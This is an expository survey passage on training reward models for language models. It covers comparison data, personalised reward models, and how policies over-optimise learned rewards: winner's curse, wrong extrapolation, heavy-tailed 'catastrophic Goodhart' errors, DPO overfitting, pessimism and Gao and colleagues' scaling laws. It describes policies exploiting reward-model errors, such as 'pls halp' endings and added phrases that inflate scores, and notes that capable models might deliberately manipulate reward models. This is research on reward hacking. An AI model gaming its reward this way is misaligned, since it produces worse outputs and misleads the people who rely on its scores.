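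Two outputs for the same prompt are often too alike for comparing them to improve the reward model much. Sun and colleagues tested this with a gold reward model as the judge and 40,000 comparisons, measuring the true reward of the best of 500 outputs. When they paired outputs of similar quality, the reward models often gave no useful improvement. Comparing answers to different prompts improved the results substantially, though the gain was small when the original pairs already differed widely in quality. A gold reward model can easily compare a poem with a recipe, but people may find such comparisons strange. Shen and colleagues found that choosing pairs with dissimilar text helped mainly their smallest model, which had 350 million parameters, and made little difference to models with a billion or more.

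Larger models need less help because they already know more. A judge's preference for a correct proof is hard to learn for a network that cannot tell whether a proof is correct. Wang and colleagues measured the value of earlier learning by training a 7-billion-parameter model on human comparisons, with and without first training it on the 15 million forum pairs:

| Test | 7,000 comparisons | 7,000 comparisons after forum training | 800,000 comparisons |
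|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 88.0% | 96.4% | 95.9% |
| Well-written but wrong answers | 78.9% | 86.6% | 83.4% |
| Choices of chatbot users | 63.3% | 64.9% | 66.2% |

The 7,000 and 800,000 comparisons come from different datasets, so the columns differ in more than dataset size. Still, forum training closed the whole gap on the first two tests and about half of it on the third. Earlier learning can replace many comparisons about correctness but is a weaker substitute for comparisons about taste.

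### Personal reward models from a few answers

People's tastes also differ, and a single reward model averages over them. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal answer and another who prefers a casual one. A shared reward model gives the two answers nearly equal scores and satisfies neither user. Training a separate model for each person would solve this but typically require thousands of comparisons per person.

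Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, reduced the number to between 10 and 20. As in the driving study, the reward is a weighted sum of features. All users share the same $J$ features, and only the weights are personal. The method has two stages:

1. Many users compare pairs of answers, and the dataset records who made each choice. A neural network learns the features from all these choices while the algorithm fits each user's weights.
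2. A new user answers a few questions. The features stay fixed, so finding the user's weights is a logistic regression with $J$ unknowns. The algorithm picks each question to reduce the remaining uncertainty about the weights.

When language models simulated the users, five answers from each user were enough to beat a standard reward model. In a test with real people, participants preferred the personalised responses to the default responses of OpenAI's GPT-4o in 67% of comparisons.

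The formula $4d/m$ implies that 20 answers give a useful but rough estimate when there are five features. The typical error in a predicted score difference is about 1 point, enough to change a predicted probability from 50% to 73%. Well-chosen questions and a prior belief about the weights reduce this error. But 20 answers cannot determine a weight for each of the thousands of numbers in an embedding, so someone has to reduce those numbers to a few features beforehand, which takes many comparisons from other people.

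Other methods rely on shared data in the same way. In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) build their shared features on top of an existing reward model and fit only a short list of weights, which add up to 1, for each new user. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) also starts from a pretrained reward model. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) states that the shared parameters should far outnumber the personal ones and that abundant data should be available for learning the shared ones. A full count of the comparisons used to train a personal reward model would therefore include other users' choices and the comparisons used to train the original reward model. As with driving, collecting more answers cannot make up for a missing feature.

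### Whether accuracy predicts the quality of the policy

A reward model's accuracy depends on which pairs we test it on. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that benchmarks use a fixed collection of outputs, whereas in reinforcement learning the reward model scores only outputs of the current policy. If the policy's outputs differ substantially from the benchmark's, the benchmark can be misleading.

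A reward model's benchmark accuracy can be a weak guide to the quality of the policy it trains. *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists eight strong reward models whose accuracy on the benchmark ranged from 55.5% to 68.5%. After reinforcement learning with each, the policies' average scores all lay between 59.5 and 60.7, and the least accurate reward model produced the best policy. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) ranked personal reward models by their benchmark scores and by the results they gave in use. The correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. For two older benchmarks, it was at most 0.14.

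Raychev and colleagues studied the question in creative writing, using language models as judges to pick the better of two stories. Some judges wrote out their reasoning first, and others answered directly. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size. But in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with the direct judges reached a higher peak. The average advantage was 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons, although only five of the eight differences were clearly above zero.

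The gold judge also answered directly, so it may have shared some biases with the direct judges. When a different language model compared the best stories from two of the settings, it chose those from the direct judges' policies in 42 of 80 cases, which could easily be chance. Another of their experiments is less open to this objection because it compares reasoning judges only with each other. One judge's accuracy rose from 59.7% to 82.3% during training, but an earlier version with an accuracy of 79.2% trained a better policy than the final one.

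Large differences in accuracy probably still matter. When Raychev and colleagues used an untrained direct judge, the policy peaked at 476 Elo points, compared with 961 when they used a trained direct judge of the same size. A gain of a few points in accuracy is much weaker evidence that the policy will improve.

A stricter accuracy test may better predict the quality of the trained policy. *R-Align* (2026) examined judges that give reasons for their choices, and counted a choice as correct only if the reasons were also sound. On one benchmark, this measure had a correlation of 0.947 with the quality of the trained policies, while plain accuracy was a weak predictor. A judge that picks the right answer for a bad reason, such as the answer's length, passes an ordinary accuracy test but can reward the wrong outputs once the policy starts to change. The stricter test can't be applied to the usual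 kind of reward model, which returns only a number.

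## How small estimation errors become over-optimisation

A reward model can be right on average and still badly overrate the output an optimiser chooses. Suppose 100 outputs are equally good, and the reward model scores each one a little too high or too low at random. The errors cancel out over the whole set, but best-of-100 keeps the output with the highest score, which is the one the model overrates most. Economists call a similar effect the winner's curse, because the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize.

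### Independent normal errors

Real outputs differ in quality, so a high score usually reflects quality in part. Let an output's learned reward be $U=V+X$, where $V$ is its true reward and $X$ is the reward model's error. Suppose $V$ and $X$ are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so that $U$ has variance 2. The largest of 100 standard normal values is 2.51 on average, so the learned reward of the best-of-100 output averages $2.51\times\sqrt2=3.55$. Since $V$ and $X$ have the same distribution, each accounts for half of this total on average, or about 1.77.

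If the error has variance $\sigma^2$ instead, the learned reward is $2.51\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$ and the true reward is $2.51/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$:

| Variance of the error | Learned reward of the best of 100 | True reward of the best of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| 0.25 | 2.80 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 4 | 5.61 | 1.12 |

As the reward model becomes less accurate, the option it ranks highest has a higher learned reward but is actually worse. Someone who compared these reward models by the learned reward of their winners would therefore pick the last one, which is the least accurate.

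With an error variance of 1, best-of-100 does about as well as best-of-16 would with a perfect reward model. The expected true reward is always half the learned reward, so both keep rising with the number of draws. The true reward reaches about 2.3 with 1,000 draws and 2.7 with 10,000.

The same conclusion holds with a KL penalty. The ideal policy multiplies each output's probability by $e^{U/\beta}=e^{V/\beta}\,e^{X/\beta}$. If $V$ and $X$ are independent, the first factor raises the true reward exactly as it would with a perfect reward model, and the second affects only the error. Weakening the penalty therefore never lowers the true reward, as long as both factors have finite averages. In the normal example, half of the KL divergence comes from raising the error.

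Gao and colleagues nevertheless measured declines in the true reward. Independent normal errors cannot explain these declines, so either the errors depend on the outputs' true quality or extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution.

### Wrong extrapolation

Suppose judges like summaries best at 50 words, and the true reward of a summary of $\ell$ words is $-(\ell-50)^2/200$. The judges have compared only summaries of 20 to 40 words. In that range longer is always better, by about 0.2 points per word on average. A reward model whose only feature is length therefore learns a score that rises by 0.2 per word. It ranks every pair of summaries in this range correctly.

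An optimiser that follows this score first raises the true reward, from −0.5 at 40 words to 0 at 50. At 60 words the true reward is back to −0.5, and at 80 words it is −4.5, the same as for a 20-word summary. The learned reward, however, rises by 8 points between 40 and 80 words. Further comparisons of 20- to 40-word summaries would only measure the slope of 0.2 more precisely. A more flexible reward model could learn that the gains shrink as summaries get longer, but its scores for 80-word summaries would still be extrapolations.

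The error here grows in the same direction as the score, so optimising the score also increases the error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives a subtler example, in which the errors average zero at every level of true reward. The true reward is a standard normal variable. The reward model scores very good and very bad outputs exactly, but when the true reward is between −1 and 1 it adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. If we keep only outputs that score above 1, their true reward averages 0.74. Raising the threshold to 3 lowers the average to 0.34, because few outputs have a true reward above 3, and most of those that score above 3 are mediocre outputs with large positive errors.

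Kwa and his co-authors state that the average returns to zero as the threshold rises further, but a direct calculation shows that it falls to a minimum of about 0.31 and then rises slowly towards 1, the top of the mediocre range. Their main point still holds, since errors that are unbiased and never very extreme can make the true reward fall.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The true reward can also fail to improve because a few outputs have enormous errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if large values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decline. Formally,

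$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{ax}\,P(X>x)=\infty\quad\text{for every } a>0.$$

The normal distribution is not heavy-tailed, but one in which $P(X>x)$ falls as $1/x^3$ is.

Kwa and colleagues proved that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have a learned reward as high as we like and a KL divergence as close to zero as we like. The proof constructs such a policy:

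1. Pick a high threshold $t$ and a constant $c$. Raise the total probability of all outputs that score above $t$ to $c/t$, keeping their relative proportions, and scale down the rest.
2. The outputs above the threshold score more than $t$ on average, so they add at least about $(c/t)\times t=c$ to the average learned reward.
3. The KL divergence is at most about $\frac{c}{t}\ln\frac{1}{P(U>t)}$.
4. With a heavy tail, the logarithm eventually becomes smaller than $at$ for any positive $a$, however small. The divergence is then below $ca$, so it shrinks to zero as $t$ grows, while the gain stays at $c$ or more.

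The table shows the KL divergence needed to gain about 10 points of learned reward in this way:

| Chance of a learned reward above $t$ | $t=1{,}000$ | $t=1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| $1/t^3$ (heavy-tailed) | 0.15 nats | 0.0003 nats |
| $e^{-t}$ | 10 nats | 10 nats |
| $e^{-t^2/2}$ (similar to normal) | 5,000 nats | 5,000,000 nats |

In the top left case, the policy produces an output with an extremely high score 1% of the time and otherwise behaves almost exactly as before. If the true reward is not heavy-tailed, such a small KL divergence can barely change the average true reward. The policy then has a much higher learned reward but is no better than the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The argument holds even if the error is not independent of the true reward.

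They proved a similar result for keeping only outputs that score above a threshold, which resembles best-of-N. The result assumes that the error is independent of the true reward, is heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense, and has a much heavier tail than the true reward. As the threshold rises, the average true reward of the selected outputs returns to that of the reference policy. This happens because an extreme score, which is the sum of the true reward and the error, usually comes from one of the two being extreme, and here that one is nearly always the error. Moderate selection can still help, so the average true reward may rise before it falls back.

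Kwa and colleagues tested whether two real reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, have heavy tails. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model looked roughly normal, as did the smaller model's scores for 30,000 random strings. The larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for text that the larger model would score highly. The highest-scoring text they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require about 13 nats, and doing so would raise the average learned reward by only 0.026. They did not search every possible string, so they could not rule out worse ones.

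They concluded that the declines Gao and colleagues measured probably came from errors that depend on the true reward, but allowed that Gao and colleagues' reward models may have had heavier tails than the two they tested themselves. Capping the learned reward would rule out catastrophic Goodhart but would not correct a reward model that extrapolates in the wrong direction.

### One wrong answer after a thousand right ones

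Errors can also be extreme when a score rests on too few comparisons. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three options whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Judges compare options 1 and 2 a thousand times, but options 1 and 3 only once.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, option 1 wins that single comparison with probability $e/(e+1)=0.73$, and option 3 wins with probability 0.27. If option 3 wins, it is unbeaten, so its best-fitting score is infinite regardless of the thousand comparisons of options 1 and 2, and the optimiser picks it. Its true reward is 0, whereas choosing among the three options at random would have averaged one third.

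A test on held-back comparisons could easily miss the problem. If the test set has the same mix of pairs, about one comparison in a thousand is between options 1 and 3, so getting that pair wrong barely lowers the reward model's accuracy. The logistic loss is more sensitive, because a single confident mistake can make it arbitrarily large, but only if the test set includes that pair.

With more options, such accidents become almost certain. If each of ten inferior options has been compared with option 1 just once, the chance that at least one of them won is 96%.

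The score need not be infinite to do harm. Suppose training stops when the learned rewards of the three options are 1, 0 and 2, and the reference policy chooses them 10%, 89% and 1% of the time. The ideal policy under a KL penalty then behaves as follows:

| Strength of the penalty, $\beta$ | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
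| 1/2 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| 1/3 | 1.45 | 0.29 |
| 1/5 | 1.93 | 0.06 |

At first the policy mostly moves from option 2 to option 1, which is a real improvement. Option 3 starts out too rare to matter, but its probability grows faster than any other option's, and it eventually replaces option 1.

### Training for one pass

Developers guarded against such errors before anyone analysed this example. They trained a reward model on each comparison only once, because a second pass through the data often made the model worse at predicting new comparisons.

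Zhu and colleagues explain why this works in a simple case. If all the scores start equal and training takes a single step, each option's score becomes proportional to its wins minus its losses. In the three-option example, option 1 typically beats option 2 in 731 of their 1,000 comparisons. Even if option 1 loses its only comparison with option 3, the net totals are 461 for option 1, 1 for option 3 and −462 for option 2, so the optimiser picks option 1.

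A full pass through a large dataset takes many steps, so the result applies only loosely to real training. Stopping early also makes the scores partly reflect how often judges have compared each option, so an excellent option with few comparisons can rank below a mediocre one with many.

### Softening the labels

Zhu and colleagues' own remedy allows longer training but gradually withdraws trust from rare comparisons. Each comparison starts with a label $y=1$, meaning that the observed winner should win with certainty. After each pass, the algorithm moves the label towards the reward model's current prediction $\hat p$:

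$$y_{\text{new}}=(1-b)\,y+b\,\hat p.$$

In their experiments with neural networks, $b$ was 0.7. If the model gives the winner of a rare comparison a 52% chance of winning and this prediction stays the same, the label falls from 100% to 66% after one pass and to 56% after two, so the comparison soon has little further effect on the model. For a pair that judges have compared many times, the score difference can reach the right value before the labels have softened much.

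The method depends on this difference in speed. Zhu and colleagues proved that if training continues until nothing changes, all the scores become equal, so the reward model has learned nothing. They also devised a version without this flaw, but it worked less well in practice and still overfitted.

They first tested label softening in a simulation with 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 options. Label softening found the best option even under strong optimisation, while the standard fit over-optimised. This is weak evidence because they show only one random run, and the outcome depends heavily on which answers the simulated judge happens to give.

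The tests with neural networks are more convincing. A gold reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled pairs of chatbot answers, and the researchers trained reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels. The standard reward models began to overfit after one or two passes through the data, but with softened labels the loss on new comparisons kept falling. When the researchers optimised a policy against the best version of each reward model, the true reward began to fall within a few thousand steps with the standard models but kept growing with softened labels. Because the best version of each standard model was used, softening the labels did more than early stopping alone. On a second dataset, of summaries, further training hardly reduced the standard models' accuracy, yet their policies were still clearly worse.

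### Unanimous answers

The infinite score in the three-option example comes from a pair on which all the answers agree. This is normal in most datasets for language models, because each pair of outputs gets only one comparison.

The problem is especially clear in direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty and rearranges it to express the reward through the policy:

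$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x).$$

Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry model cancels $Z(x)$. The predicted probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$ is then the logistic function of

$$\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right].$$

If $y_w$ won every time, the best fit makes the bracket infinite, so the policy never produces $y_l$. The constant $\beta$ was supposed to keep the policy close to the reference policy, but it cannot do so here because multiplying infinity by $\beta$ still gives infinity. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) derives the same result and credits the underlying argument to work from 2023.

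*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a remedy that Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023. Their method does not assume the Bradley-Terry model. It trains the policy to bring the expression above to exactly one half, rather than as high as possible. With $\beta=0.1$, the target for the bracket is 5, so training aims to make the winner's odds against the loser about 150 times what they were under the reference policy. A larger $\beta$ gives a smaller target, so the constant limits the policy again. In a small simulated problem, Azar and colleagues found that DPO could overfit but their method did not.

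### Accurate estimates and a bad policy

It may seem that a limit on the size of the scores would solve the problem. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, show that it does not. Their reward is linear in $d$ known features, as in the earlier estimate of $4d/m$, but with a limit on the size of both the weights and the features. Let $\Sigma$ be the average of $\Delta\Delta^\top$ over the compared pairs, with $\Delta$ again the difference between the two outputs' features. If $\hat\theta$ is the best-fitting set of weights after $m$ comparisons and $\theta^*$ is the true one, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

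$$\sqrt{(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top\Sigma\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*)}\;\le\;C\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 m}}.$$

Here $C$ is a constant and $\gamma$ is the smallest Fisher information that a comparison can have within the allowed range of scores. If some directions have no comparisons, the bound needs a small correction. The left side is the typical error in the predicted score differences of the compared pairs, and it shrinks at the rate $\sqrt{d/m}$.

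But a feature that rarely differs between compared outputs contributes almost nothing to the left side, so its weight can be badly wrong. The researchers demonstrate this with four options and true weights of −1, 0.1 and 0.9:

| Option | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| C | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| D | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

All but one of the comparisons are between A and B, which differ only in the second feature. The other is between B and C and provides the only evidence about the first feature. B wins it 27% of the time, which makes the fitted weight of the first feature positive, although its true value is −1. In that case A or B gets the highest score, although both are at least one point worse than D. The average loss from trusting the fitted weights stays above 0.1 however many times judges compare A with B. Yet the bound on the estimation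 error keeps shrinking, because the comparison between B and C makes up an ever smaller share of the data.

### Coverage and pessimism

The evidence was good enough to choose correctly, because D differs from C only in the second feature, and the comparisons of A and B measure that feature's weight well. Policy optimisation has to account for which scores are unreliable, and pessimism does this by lowering each learned reward in proportion to its uncertainty.

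Zhu and colleagues choose the policy with the highest lower bound on its average reward. Write $\bar\phi_\pi$ for the average features of a policy's outputs, and $v$ for a fixed set of features to measure from, such as those most common in the data. The lower bound is

$$\hat\theta\cdot(\bar\phi_\pi-v)-f\,\big\lVert\Sigma^{-1/2}(\bar\phi_\pi-v)\big\rVert,$$

where $f$ is the bound on the estimation error from the previous formula. The second term is large for a policy that relies on features the comparisons have hardly tested. In the example, it heavily penalises A and B, and D wins once there are enough comparisons.

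They proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the pessimistic policy falls short of the best policy $\pi^*$ by at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 m}}\;\big\lVert\Sigma^{-1/2}(\bar\phi_{\pi^*}-v)\big\rVert.$$

The last factor measures coverage. Suppose the best policy stands out by one unit of a single feature, and only one comparison in 100 tests that feature, also with a difference of one unit. The factor is then 10, and reaching a given quality takes 100 times as many comparisons as it would if every comparison tested that feature.

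The bound on the shortfall depends on coverage of the best policy only. Suppose all the lower bounds are valid. The chosen policy's true reward is at least its own lower bound, which is at least as high as the best policy's lower bound. The shortfall therefore cannot exceed the gap between the best policy's true reward and its lower bound. Uncertainty about bad outputs does no harm, because pessimism keeps the optimiser away from them. The same reasoning works for any other policy, so if the comparisons don't cover the best policy, the chosen policy still does at least nearly as well as the best one they do cover.

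Zhu and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case. They simulated the four-option example with between 10 and 500 comparisons, repeating each run 100 times. The error of the fitted weights on the compared pairs shrank as expected, but the policy based directly on those weights still performed poorly. The pessimistic policy used the same weights, and its shortfall fell towards zero.

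This success depends on the limit on the weights. In a later simulation by the same researchers, with unlimited scores, the pessimistic policy over-optimised too. They attribute this to the missing limit. Subtracting a finite penalty from an infinite score leaves it infinite. The theory also assumes fixed features, but a neural reward model learns its features from the data and has no exact formula for its uncertainty. Developers can approximate the uncertainty, for example by training several reward models and checking where their scores differ.

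### Pessimism without measuring uncertainty

Recent theory tries to avoid the need for an uncertainty estimate. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe a method that Cen and co-workers published in 2025. It chooses the reward function $r$ that minimises

$$-\ell(r)+\alpha J(r),$$

where $\ell(r)$ is the log-likelihood of the comparisons, $\alpha$ is a constant, and $J(r)$ is the largest improvement over some fixed policy, after the KL penalty, that an optimiser could achieve if $r$ were the true reward. Among reward functions that fit the comparisons about equally well, the method prefers the one that offers the optimiser least.

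In the three-option example, an infinite score for option 3 would make $J(r)$ infinite, so the method rules it out. With a suitable $\alpha$, the penalty can outweigh the single comparison that option 3 won, but it hardly changes a score difference based on a thousand comparisons. Like DPO, the method can train the policy directly, in which case the penalty becomes an extra term that discourages the policy from giving the fixed policy's outputs very low probability.

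Chen and colleagues' guarantee for this method applies only when new comparisons arrive during optimisation, in which case the method reverses the sign of the penalty to encourage exploration. For DPO, *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) assumes that every true reward lies between 0 and some maximum. Under the Bradley-Terry model, even the worst output then has some chance of winning a comparison, so winning every recorded comparison never justifies an infinite score.

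## Over-optimisation measured against the number of comparisons

In the three-option example, the true reward rises and then falls as the KL penalty weakens. Stiennon and colleagues found the same pattern with human judges. They trained a range of policies against one reward model, an early version with 1.3 billion parameters fitted to about 47,000 comparisons, and varied the KL penalty to control how far each policy moved. Halving the penalty from 0.10 to 0.05, for example, raised the KL divergence from 3.8 to 19 nats. Judges then compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones.

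Light optimisation improved the summaries. As optimisation grew stronger, judges chose them less often, and their actual share of wins fell further below the share the reward model predicted. Eventually, policies with a higher predicted share of wins had a lower actual share. The policy at 250 nats, which produced the "pls halp" endings, comes from this experiment.

Some of the errors that a policy can exploit are easy to find. The researchers added "What should I do?" to human-written summaries of posts from a Reddit forum where people tell embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice. This made the summaries worse, but a reward model with 1.3 billion parameters scored them higher than the originals in 66% of cases, while one with 6.7 billion parameters did so in only 25%.

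Reward models also become less accurate on the outputs of a policy trained to maximise their scores. The larger reward model agreed with judges on 70% of pairs from a policy trained only by imitation, and on 62% of pairs from a policy of the same size trained on human feedback. Judges' agreement with one another also fell, from 71% to about 60%, so the second set of summaries was probably harder to tell apart, which may explain part of the reward model's drop in accuracy.

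These results come from one task and a few reward models. Finding out how the curve depends on the number of comparisons requires many such curves, and each point on each curve needs many judgements. If one policy really beats another 52% of the time, it takes about 1,700 judgements to establish with 95% confidence that it is better.

### A gold reward model in place of the judges

Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by letting a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the judges. The experiment went as follows:

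1. A GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion parameters, trained to imitate human answers, wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions.
2. The gold model scored both answers, and the researchers recorded the higher-scoring one as the winner. They made 100,000 comparisons in this way and held back 10,000 for testing.
3. They trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 comparisons.
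4. They optimised the policy against each of these, using best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and had the gold model score the results. The reinforcement learning had no KL penalty in most runs.

The gold score serves as the true reward. The researchers set its average for the starting policy to zero and its variance to 1.

One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a learned reward model of only 12 million parameters choosing among the answers:

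| Number of draws | Chosen answer | Learned reward | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

As more draws are added for a single prompt, the highest learned reward never falls, because the larger set still includes the earlier winner. The gold score of the selected draw rises and falls irregularly, and only its average over many prompts follows a smooth curve.

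### The two formulas and their peaks

Gao and colleagues describe these averages as functions of $d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$. For small changes to a policy, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves like an ordinary distance. The formulas that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d),$$

where $R$ is the true reward. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. Roughly, $a$ says how fast the policy improves at first and $b$ how fast the improvement wears off.

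The true reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-N, the slope is $a-2bd$, so the peak is at $d=a/(2b)$. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $a-b-b\ln d$, so the peak is where $\ln d=a/b-1$. At that point $a-b\ln d$ equals $b$, so the true reward is $bd$.

| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | $a/2b$ | $e^{a/b-1}$ |
| True reward at the peak | $a^2/4b$ | $b\,e^{a/b-1}$ |
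| Distance at which all the gains are gone | $a/b$ | $e^{a/b}$ |
| KL divergence there, compared with the peak | 4 times | 7.4 times |

(A caption in the original paper gives $a/2b$ as the highest score under best-of-N. That is where the peak occurs, not how high it is.)

With invented values of $a=1$ and $b=0.2$ for best-of-N, the true reward peaks at 1.25 standard deviations above the start. This happens at $d=2.5$, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 draws. Losing the whole gain would take 25 nats, or about 200 billion draws, so the amount of sampling required protects best-of-N from its worst outcomes. Reinforcement learning lacks this protection, and without a penalty its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

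In reinforcement learning, the position of the peak is also very sensitive to the quality of the reward model. If a better model lowers $b$ enough to raise $a/b$ from 3 to 4, the KL divergence at the peak becomes 7.4 times as large.

The best-of-N formula is worth taking seriously because the researchers chose it when they had data only up to 1,000 draws, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000 draws. The formula for reinforcement learning is less secure because its slope is infinite at $d=0$, which cannot be right. The finite-slope alternatives the researchers tried either extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

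They connect the two constants with different kinds of error. The learned reward rises roughly in a straight line with $d$. Independent normal errors would make the true reward rise less steeply but still in a straight line, which would lower $a$. Wrong extrapolation bends the line downwards, so they attribute $b$ mainly to that. With 90,000 comparisons, $b$ fell steadily as the reward models got larger, while in reinforcement learning a single value of $a$ fitted all sizes. On this reading, a larger reward model helps mostly by extrapolating better.

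### What more comparisons changed

To measure the effect of data, Gao and colleagues trained reward models with 12 million parameters on datasets of different sizes and optimised against them with both methods. For best-of-N, they also tried every combination of dataset size and reward model size. With more comparisons, the true reward was higher and declined less.

Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance and were also of little use for optimisation. Above that number every model improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. The larger models needed roughly as many comparisons as the smaller ones before they began to improve, even though they started with more knowledge. The researchers were wary of this result because it contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal findings, and they allowed that it might be an artefact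 of their set-up.

Another possibility was that 2,000 comparisons simply gave the network too few training steps. They tested this by going through the same comparisons four times:

| Training data | Logistic loss on new comparisons |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 |
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 |

These figures are averages over reward models of different sizes. A well-calibrated model that was equally confident about every pair would have a loss of 0.686 if it were right 56% of the time, and 0.655 if it were right 64% of the time. The three extra passes barely reduced the loss and did not change the true reward after optimisation. Training on four times as many comparisons for the same number of steps gave a substantially better policy.

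New comparisons can also be redundant. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes reward models trained on scientists' ratings of research hypotheses. Ranking five hypotheses gives ten pairwise comparisons, but six of these follow from the four between neighbours in the ranking. When the researchers included comparisons that followed from others, accuracy was near 90% on the training data and below 60% on new pairs, so they kept only the comparisons between neighbours. The number of comparisons can therefore greatly overstate how much information a reward model gets.

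Gao and colleagues found that the constants $a$ and $b$ changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, but they found no similarly clean relationship with the number of comparisons. Their experiment supports the claim that more comparisons delay and reduce over-optimisation, but it does not give a formula for how much. Aouad and colleagues gave the first formula for the best achievable true reward in 2026.

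They also considered a simpler idea, that only the loss on held-out comparisons might matter. Two reward models with the same loss would then withstand optimisation equally well, even if one was small and trained on many comparisons and the other was large and trained on few. They call the evidence for this weak. If the idea is right, it applies only to reward models trained in the same way on the same kind of pairs. Across different kinds of reward models, a better test score often fails to produce a better policy, as the results on benchmark accuracy show.

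### Larger policies and stronger optimisers

Gao and colleagues optimised policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same small reward model. The larger policy started out better and gained less. Its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's, even though a more capable policy might be expected to find the reward model's mistakes sooner. The gap between learned and true reward was also nearly the same. Results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter reward model. The researchers suggest that a larger policy may merely start from a better imitation of the human answers.

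That is reassuring, but it is based on two policy sizes and on policies that find the reward model's errors by trial and error. The researchers did not think their models could deliberately manipulate a reward model. They warned that the formulas might break down for models that can, and advised caution in extrapolating. Policies are now far more capable than the GPT-3 models of 2022, so the warning matters more than it did then.

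How far a policy can safely move also depends on the method, because reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than best-of-N. The curves for the two methods look much more alike when compared at the same learned reward, although reinforcement learning starts with a wider gap between the two rewards and reaches a higher peak. Stiennon and colleagues found something similar with human judges, who rated summaries from both methods about equally good at a given average learned reward. For a particular reward model, the learned reward may therefore be a better warning sign than KL divergence when someone switches optimisers.

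### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that over-optimisation also occurs with DPO, even though DPO never queries a reward model about new outputs. They used about 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries and three methods: DPO, Azar and colleagues' method with its fixed target, and SLiC, which stops increasing the winner's lead once it reaches a set margin. They used each method to train policies with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters at seven strengths of the KL constraint. They then measured how often the resulting summaries beat the ones in the dataset, with OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge.

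With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Azar and colleagues' method was the least affected. With a loose constraint, policies typically performed best after a quarter of the data, or about 23,000 comparisons, and got worse over the remaining 69,000.

In these methods, each comparison also pushes the policy further from where it started, so the amount of optimisation rises with the amount of data. We therefore can't conclude that the extra comparisons were harmful as evidence. With a separate reward model, a developer can collect 90,000 comparisons and still optimise the policy only a little.

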